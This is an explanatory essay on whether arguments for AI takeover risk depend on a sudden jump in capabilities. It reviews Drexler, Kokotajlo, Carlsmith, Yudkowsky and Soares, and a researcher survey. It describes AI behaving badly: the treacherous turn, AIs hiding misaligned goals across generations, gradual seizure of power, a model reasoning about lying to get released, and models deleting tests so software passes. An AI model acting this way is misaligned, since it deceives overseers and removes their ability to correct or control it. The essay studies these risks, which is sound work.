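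Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that there would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing range of services, each with a bounded task. Together, these services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including research into better AI. Self-improvement would then happen across an industry, without any one machine rewriting itself, and no service would need goals for the world as a whole.

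If Drexler was right, the classic argument loses the agent at its center. But customers might still prefer an agent. Someone who wants a company run may not want to coordinate a hundred services, and those services would make an agent easier to build. Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero also applies here, because customers would switch to a single general design that outperformed a collection of specialized parts. Drexler showed that people could have very powerful AI without building a world-spanning agent, but he left open whether they would build one anyway.

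### Goals and abilities

The orthogonality thesis is that a brilliant machine *could* have an absurd goal. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel objected that we can learn little from this about how likely such a machine is. In machine learning, the same training develops a system's goals and its abilities together. This differs from the natural picture in which developers build an intelligent system first and give it a goal afterward, as in Yudkowsky's example of attaching motors to a machine that answers questions about paperclips.

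If a company trains a robot cook and rewards it only for speed, the robot will serve raw chicken long before it becomes a brilliant cook. The company will have to change the reward to get a product it can sell, so part of the work on the robot's goals is also work on its abilities. The instrumental convergence thesis faces the same difficulty. Perhaps most possible goals would lead a powerful agent to seize resources, but that would make a dangerous goal likely only if developers chose goals more or less at random.

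Defenders of the classic argument can reply with the treacherous turn. Training corrects a robot's goals only so far as they affect its behavior. A robot cook that wants good meals and one that wants high ratings will behave the same way until the second finds a way to fake the ratings. This reply is serious, but it again relies on a discontinuity, because on Adamczewski's account a treacherous turn is likely to succeed only if there is a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

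### Risks that do not depend on a jump

Christiano and Grace kept the alignment problem but dropped the premise of a discontinuity. As Adamczewski summarizes their view, people have to solve the problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy, or human values will gradually fade from prominence. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained in his comments that no AI has to beat the others in this gradual scenario, because the gap that matters is between AIs and humans, not between the leading AI and the next.

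Suppose, for example, that AI systems run 1% of the economy, and that the part they run grows by 20% a year while the part people run grows by 3%. AIs would run half of the economy after about 30 years and 99% after about 60, even if there were a thousand of them and none ever got ahead of the others. This might be harmless if they faithfully carried out their owners' wishes. But if their goals were slightly wrong, the future would gradually come to reflect those goals without anyone seizing power.

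Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Grace were agnostic about whether to call this an existential risk. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace wrote that the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely.

Shah raised the obvious objection to this view, that people would fix the misalignment early, while AI systems are still weak. He replied that, as described above, early repairs may be hard and a flawed system may still be useful. He did expect humanity to cope, but mostly because of what he called "meta-level faith in humanity". He thought nobody had a good account of why the problem would not arise or how people would fix it. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in 2021. He expected that when an early AI learned to avoid whatever its operators would notice and dislike, they would be pleased with how well it behaved, though neither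 he nor Shah showed that early repair would fail.

Adamczewski also discusses three risks unrelated to alignment. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what people value. None of these crucially relies on a discontinuity, but he judged that they are rarely existential in scale and that the newer arguments had been worked out in less detail than the old one. Shah added that it was unclear why such dangers were specific to AI, since any important technology might bring them. Another commenter noted that worries about an arms race are still linked to the classic argument, because states race when they expect a sudden gain in capability to benefit whoever achieves it first, and they could act on that expectation even if it were wrong.

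## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump: replies and evidence since 2019

Adamczewski held that three steps of the classic argument depend on a discontinuity: one AI gaining a decisive lead, developers having no chance to learn from mistakes, and the treacherous turn. Several writers have since tried to defend the same steps, or the same conclusion, assuming only gradual progress.

### A decisive lead without a jump

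Three months after the essay appeared, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted the critics' premise by assuming, as Christiano did, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

His evidence comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough to do the same.

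No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution, so he had to explain why an AI project might. A project can use public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so it does not need to out-invent the rest of the world. England failed to keep its early machinery secret, but a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

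In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and one of them is still six months ahead when progress is very fast. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. The rates he gives imply 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range reaches the 30 years his historical argument requires.

The earlier example of two projects six months apart can be put as a formula. If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, then

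leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(L/D)

A leader six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Neither case involves a jump, but the larger advantage requires the lead to stay at six months while the doubling time falls.

Kokotajlo later decided that *L* would probably not stay the same. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written around January 2021, he said he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects would behave like this if each relied entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like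 a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

In the extreme case, all further progress is public and the leader stays 1.4 times as capable as its rival. By the time capability doubles every month, its six-month lead has shrunk to two weeks. A gradual takeoff could therefore leave the leader anywhere from 1.4 to 64 times as capable as its rival, depending on how much of the progress happens in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He expected the company to take over the US government through lobbying and activism that its technology made more effective, rather than fight it.

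Speed also affects how much developers can learn. If capability doubles every month, they will encounter every intermediate system on the way to a thousandfold gain, but the gain will take only ten months. They could see many accidents without having time to work out what caused them. A fast enough gradual takeoff could therefore fill part of the role that Adamczewski gave to a discontinuity in the argument.

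Some of the dispute is about what "discontinuity" means. In 2018 Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that people mostly used the word for misreadings of his view. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes his explanation that he expected various teams to build various kinds of AI, some of which would improve extremely steeply once they worked at all. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned smoothly, but on a much steeper curve than earlier programs. Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean that one system did far better than the one before it, however smoothly the new system had learned. Soares was still predicting a discontinuity in that sense, which is also the sense that matters for rivals and for safety testing.

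### How much the argument had changed

Sammy Martin argued in 2020 that the shift in the arguments had been exaggerated. He thought people had become less confident of a discontinuity but had kept their basic assumptions. Believers in a discontinuity and sceptics agreed that an AI able to match humans at everything would improve very quickly. They disagreed about how much AI would have sped up progress before then.

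Martin was right that the two camps share a good deal, but Adamczewski's three steps depend on exactly the point where they disagree. Martin noted that this disagreement also matters in practice. Some researchers hope to have weaker AIs supervise slightly stronger ones, which could work even in a very fast takeoff if progress is continuous. It would probably fail if there were a jump, because the supervisor would be too far behind the system it was checking.

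In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, answered Adamczewski by name. He accepted that the arguments had drifted in places but thought their basic thrust had stayed "pretty constant". On this argument, advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower people if their objectives were wrong. Carlsmith did not treat a discontinuous takeoff as essential to the argument, though others sometimes did.

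Carlsmith pointed out that "takeoff" can mean several things. A takeoff can be fast, discontinuous, or so concentrated that one group ends up far ahead of the rest. The word can also refer to AI speeding up AI research in general, without any single system rewriting itself. His own argument assumes none of these. Its premises are that by 2070 people will be able to build capable agents that make plans, and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. Some of the agents in use will seek power, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. As in Christiano and Grace's gradual scenario, no single AI has to win for this to happen.

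Because Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a discontinuity, he has to explain why people would see the warnings and still fail to fix the problem. He shares the concern that punishing an AI for lying may only make it a better liar. More capable systems will also make fewer visible mistakes whether or not their goals have improved, which could make an old problem look solved. And some companies or governments may go ahead with systems they know are flawed. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

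All this shows that someone can argue for AI risk without a discontinuity, but not that Bostrom's argument didn't need one, which was Adamczewski's question. Carlsmith's conclusion is also weaker than "likely", since he put the risk at about 5% by 2070 and raised that to more than 10% in May 2022. Part of the difference is unrelated to takeoff, because his estimate also allows for the chance that nobody builds such systems by then.

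### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky later took the bolder position that even perfectly smooth progress leads to a moment when developers have to succeed on their first attempt. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) similarly claims that developers will face many alignment problems for the first time when failure is already fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares argued the point at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement.

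*A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints the part of the supplement that divides AI development into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it could if it preferred to. Researchers can run their tests only Before, but the results have to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town only because its people can still beat him up.

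*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, denies that a rapid intelligence explosion is essential to its case. It compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth when there is time for only one launch. The engineers have one chance, however much they learned from earlier missions. The book's scenario deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a similar story about thousands of AIs.

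In this version of the argument, the stakes jump even if capability does not. An AI may be only slightly more capable than the one before it, but if the earlier one would have lost a fight with humanity and the new one would win, they face very different choices. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describes the danger as staying flat while capability climbs steadily, then turning upward.

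Christiano had already replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but thought they could still learn from earlier failures. They could, for example, study in advance how an AI might come to behave well in order to deceive its makers. He also thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He worried that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so the market would not force them to solve it in time. He thought gradual progress could still end suddenly, and saw a good chance of an abrupt AI "coup" that would leave people little opportunity to resist.

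*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar objections from the book's critics. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people would first align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align a more capable one, and so on. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, thinks continuous progress gives people more than one chance. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asks which dangerous behaviors would really be absent from weaker models if people looked hard enough for them.

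An alignment researcher who replied to the supplement extended the story of Bob. He argued that Bob would realistically start as an intern and rise to manager, mayor and provincial governor before anyone made him dictator. Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly throughout that career, while he was still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher found this very unlikely, though he could imagine people explaining Bob's failures away.

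The risk depends heavily on whether flaws stay hidden. As an invented example, suppose developers build 20 systems in a row, and each has a 10% chance of introducing a new dangerous flaw. If developers find and fix every flaw before building the next system, the last system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If flaws stay hidden and pass from each system to the next, that chance is 88%.

For flaws to stay hidden, AIs would have to be patient. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover even with a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt would warn everybody. It could wait if it trusted its successors to share its goals. The later argument therefore doesn't depend on a jump in capability, but it still depends on the treacherous turn and on AIs hiding their goals through many generations of systems. That might happen, but it is hard to be nearly certain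 that it will. MIRI's research leadership nevertheless puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully. A Lawfare review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that the book does not settle.

### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They cited Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo on how the arguments had changed, and said it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it.

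In one scenario, labeled "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, which is close to the classic argument. In another, many AIs seek influence and cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough. The other three were AIs pursuing easily measured goals instead of what people want, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for anything else.

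Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". This fits Adamczewski's impression of a shift, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that respondents might have raised their estimates for other scenarios instead. Suppose someone has always put the risk from a single, suddenly powerful AI at 2%, and has raised their estimate of all other AI risks from 2% to 8%. The single AI's share of the total falls from a half to a fifth, though the person has not changed their mind about takeoff.

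The three surveyors also regretted the label, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and said they would do many things differently another time. The median respondent gave the three scenarios involving misaligned AI a combined 50%, so the survey doesn't suggest that researchers had stopped worrying about it.

### How fast AI is improving

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* checks Yudkowsky's predictions against events and finds that the sharp gain in capability he expected had not arrived, even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. One commenter found this unsurprising, arguing that AI-driven improvement had hardly begun because models still needed people to direct them and tended to go in circles when left alone. If that is right, the lack of a sharp gain so far is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can do research without help.

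AI progress has been fast as well as smooth. A commenter on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which show that the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. If overall capability grew that fast, it would double every six months, and a developer with a six-month lead would have AI twice as capable as its rival's.

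Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In 2025 MIRI said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. He still thinks AI could go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years. That would be fast, though slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky considered in 2013.

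A transition could be very fast, taking only a few years, without a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all jobs to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Even Christiano may have moved toward expecting a faster takeoff. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports him as saying in conversation that a slow takeoff, by his own definition, is now only 40% likely. That leaves a 60% chance of a faster one, up from the one in three he once gave. But his definition is based on the growth of the world economy, which could lag well behind progress in AI, so the 60% is not his probability of a discontinuity.

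### Whether one developer is pulling ahead

By 2025, even Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was hard to predict whether a single AI would come to dominate, according to a passage from their supplement that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes. Comparing companies' released products would not settle the question, because companies can keep stronger models to themselves, as they do at the start of Kokotajlo's scenario. His correction suggests asking instead how much of each company's progress its rivals can share.

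### Whether AI systems are giving themselves away

Adamczewski's reasoning implies that if progress is gradual, weak AIs will try to deceive people, do it badly, and get caught, and this has happened. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret under evaluation and reasoned, not very competently, about when lying would help it get released. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found similar behavior that year in OpenAI's o1-preview. MIRI's researchers note that the first AIs to show such behavior are bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude too early that it is harmless. The researchers expect the problem to become more serious as AI becomes more capable.

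These cases count against the version of the treacherous turn in which nobody sees anything until it is too late. It is much less clear whether developers are fixing the underlying problem. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that Anthropic's checks rely on its models being too weak to hide misaligned goals, an assumption that is becoming less safe. Another replies that current models get software to pass its tests by deleting the tests less often than earlier models did. As Carlsmith warned, a fall in visible failures does not show which of them is right.

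The warnings have not stopped development either. *Contra Collier on IABIED* describes a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most developers change course. This is closer to Carlsmith's account, in which people have the evidence and carry on, than to the classic one.

Christiano, the best-known critic of the idea of a sudden jump, thinks AI is dangerous even if progress is gradual. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he wrote that powerful AI systems "have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He also saw a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he had thought the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge were about even, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.
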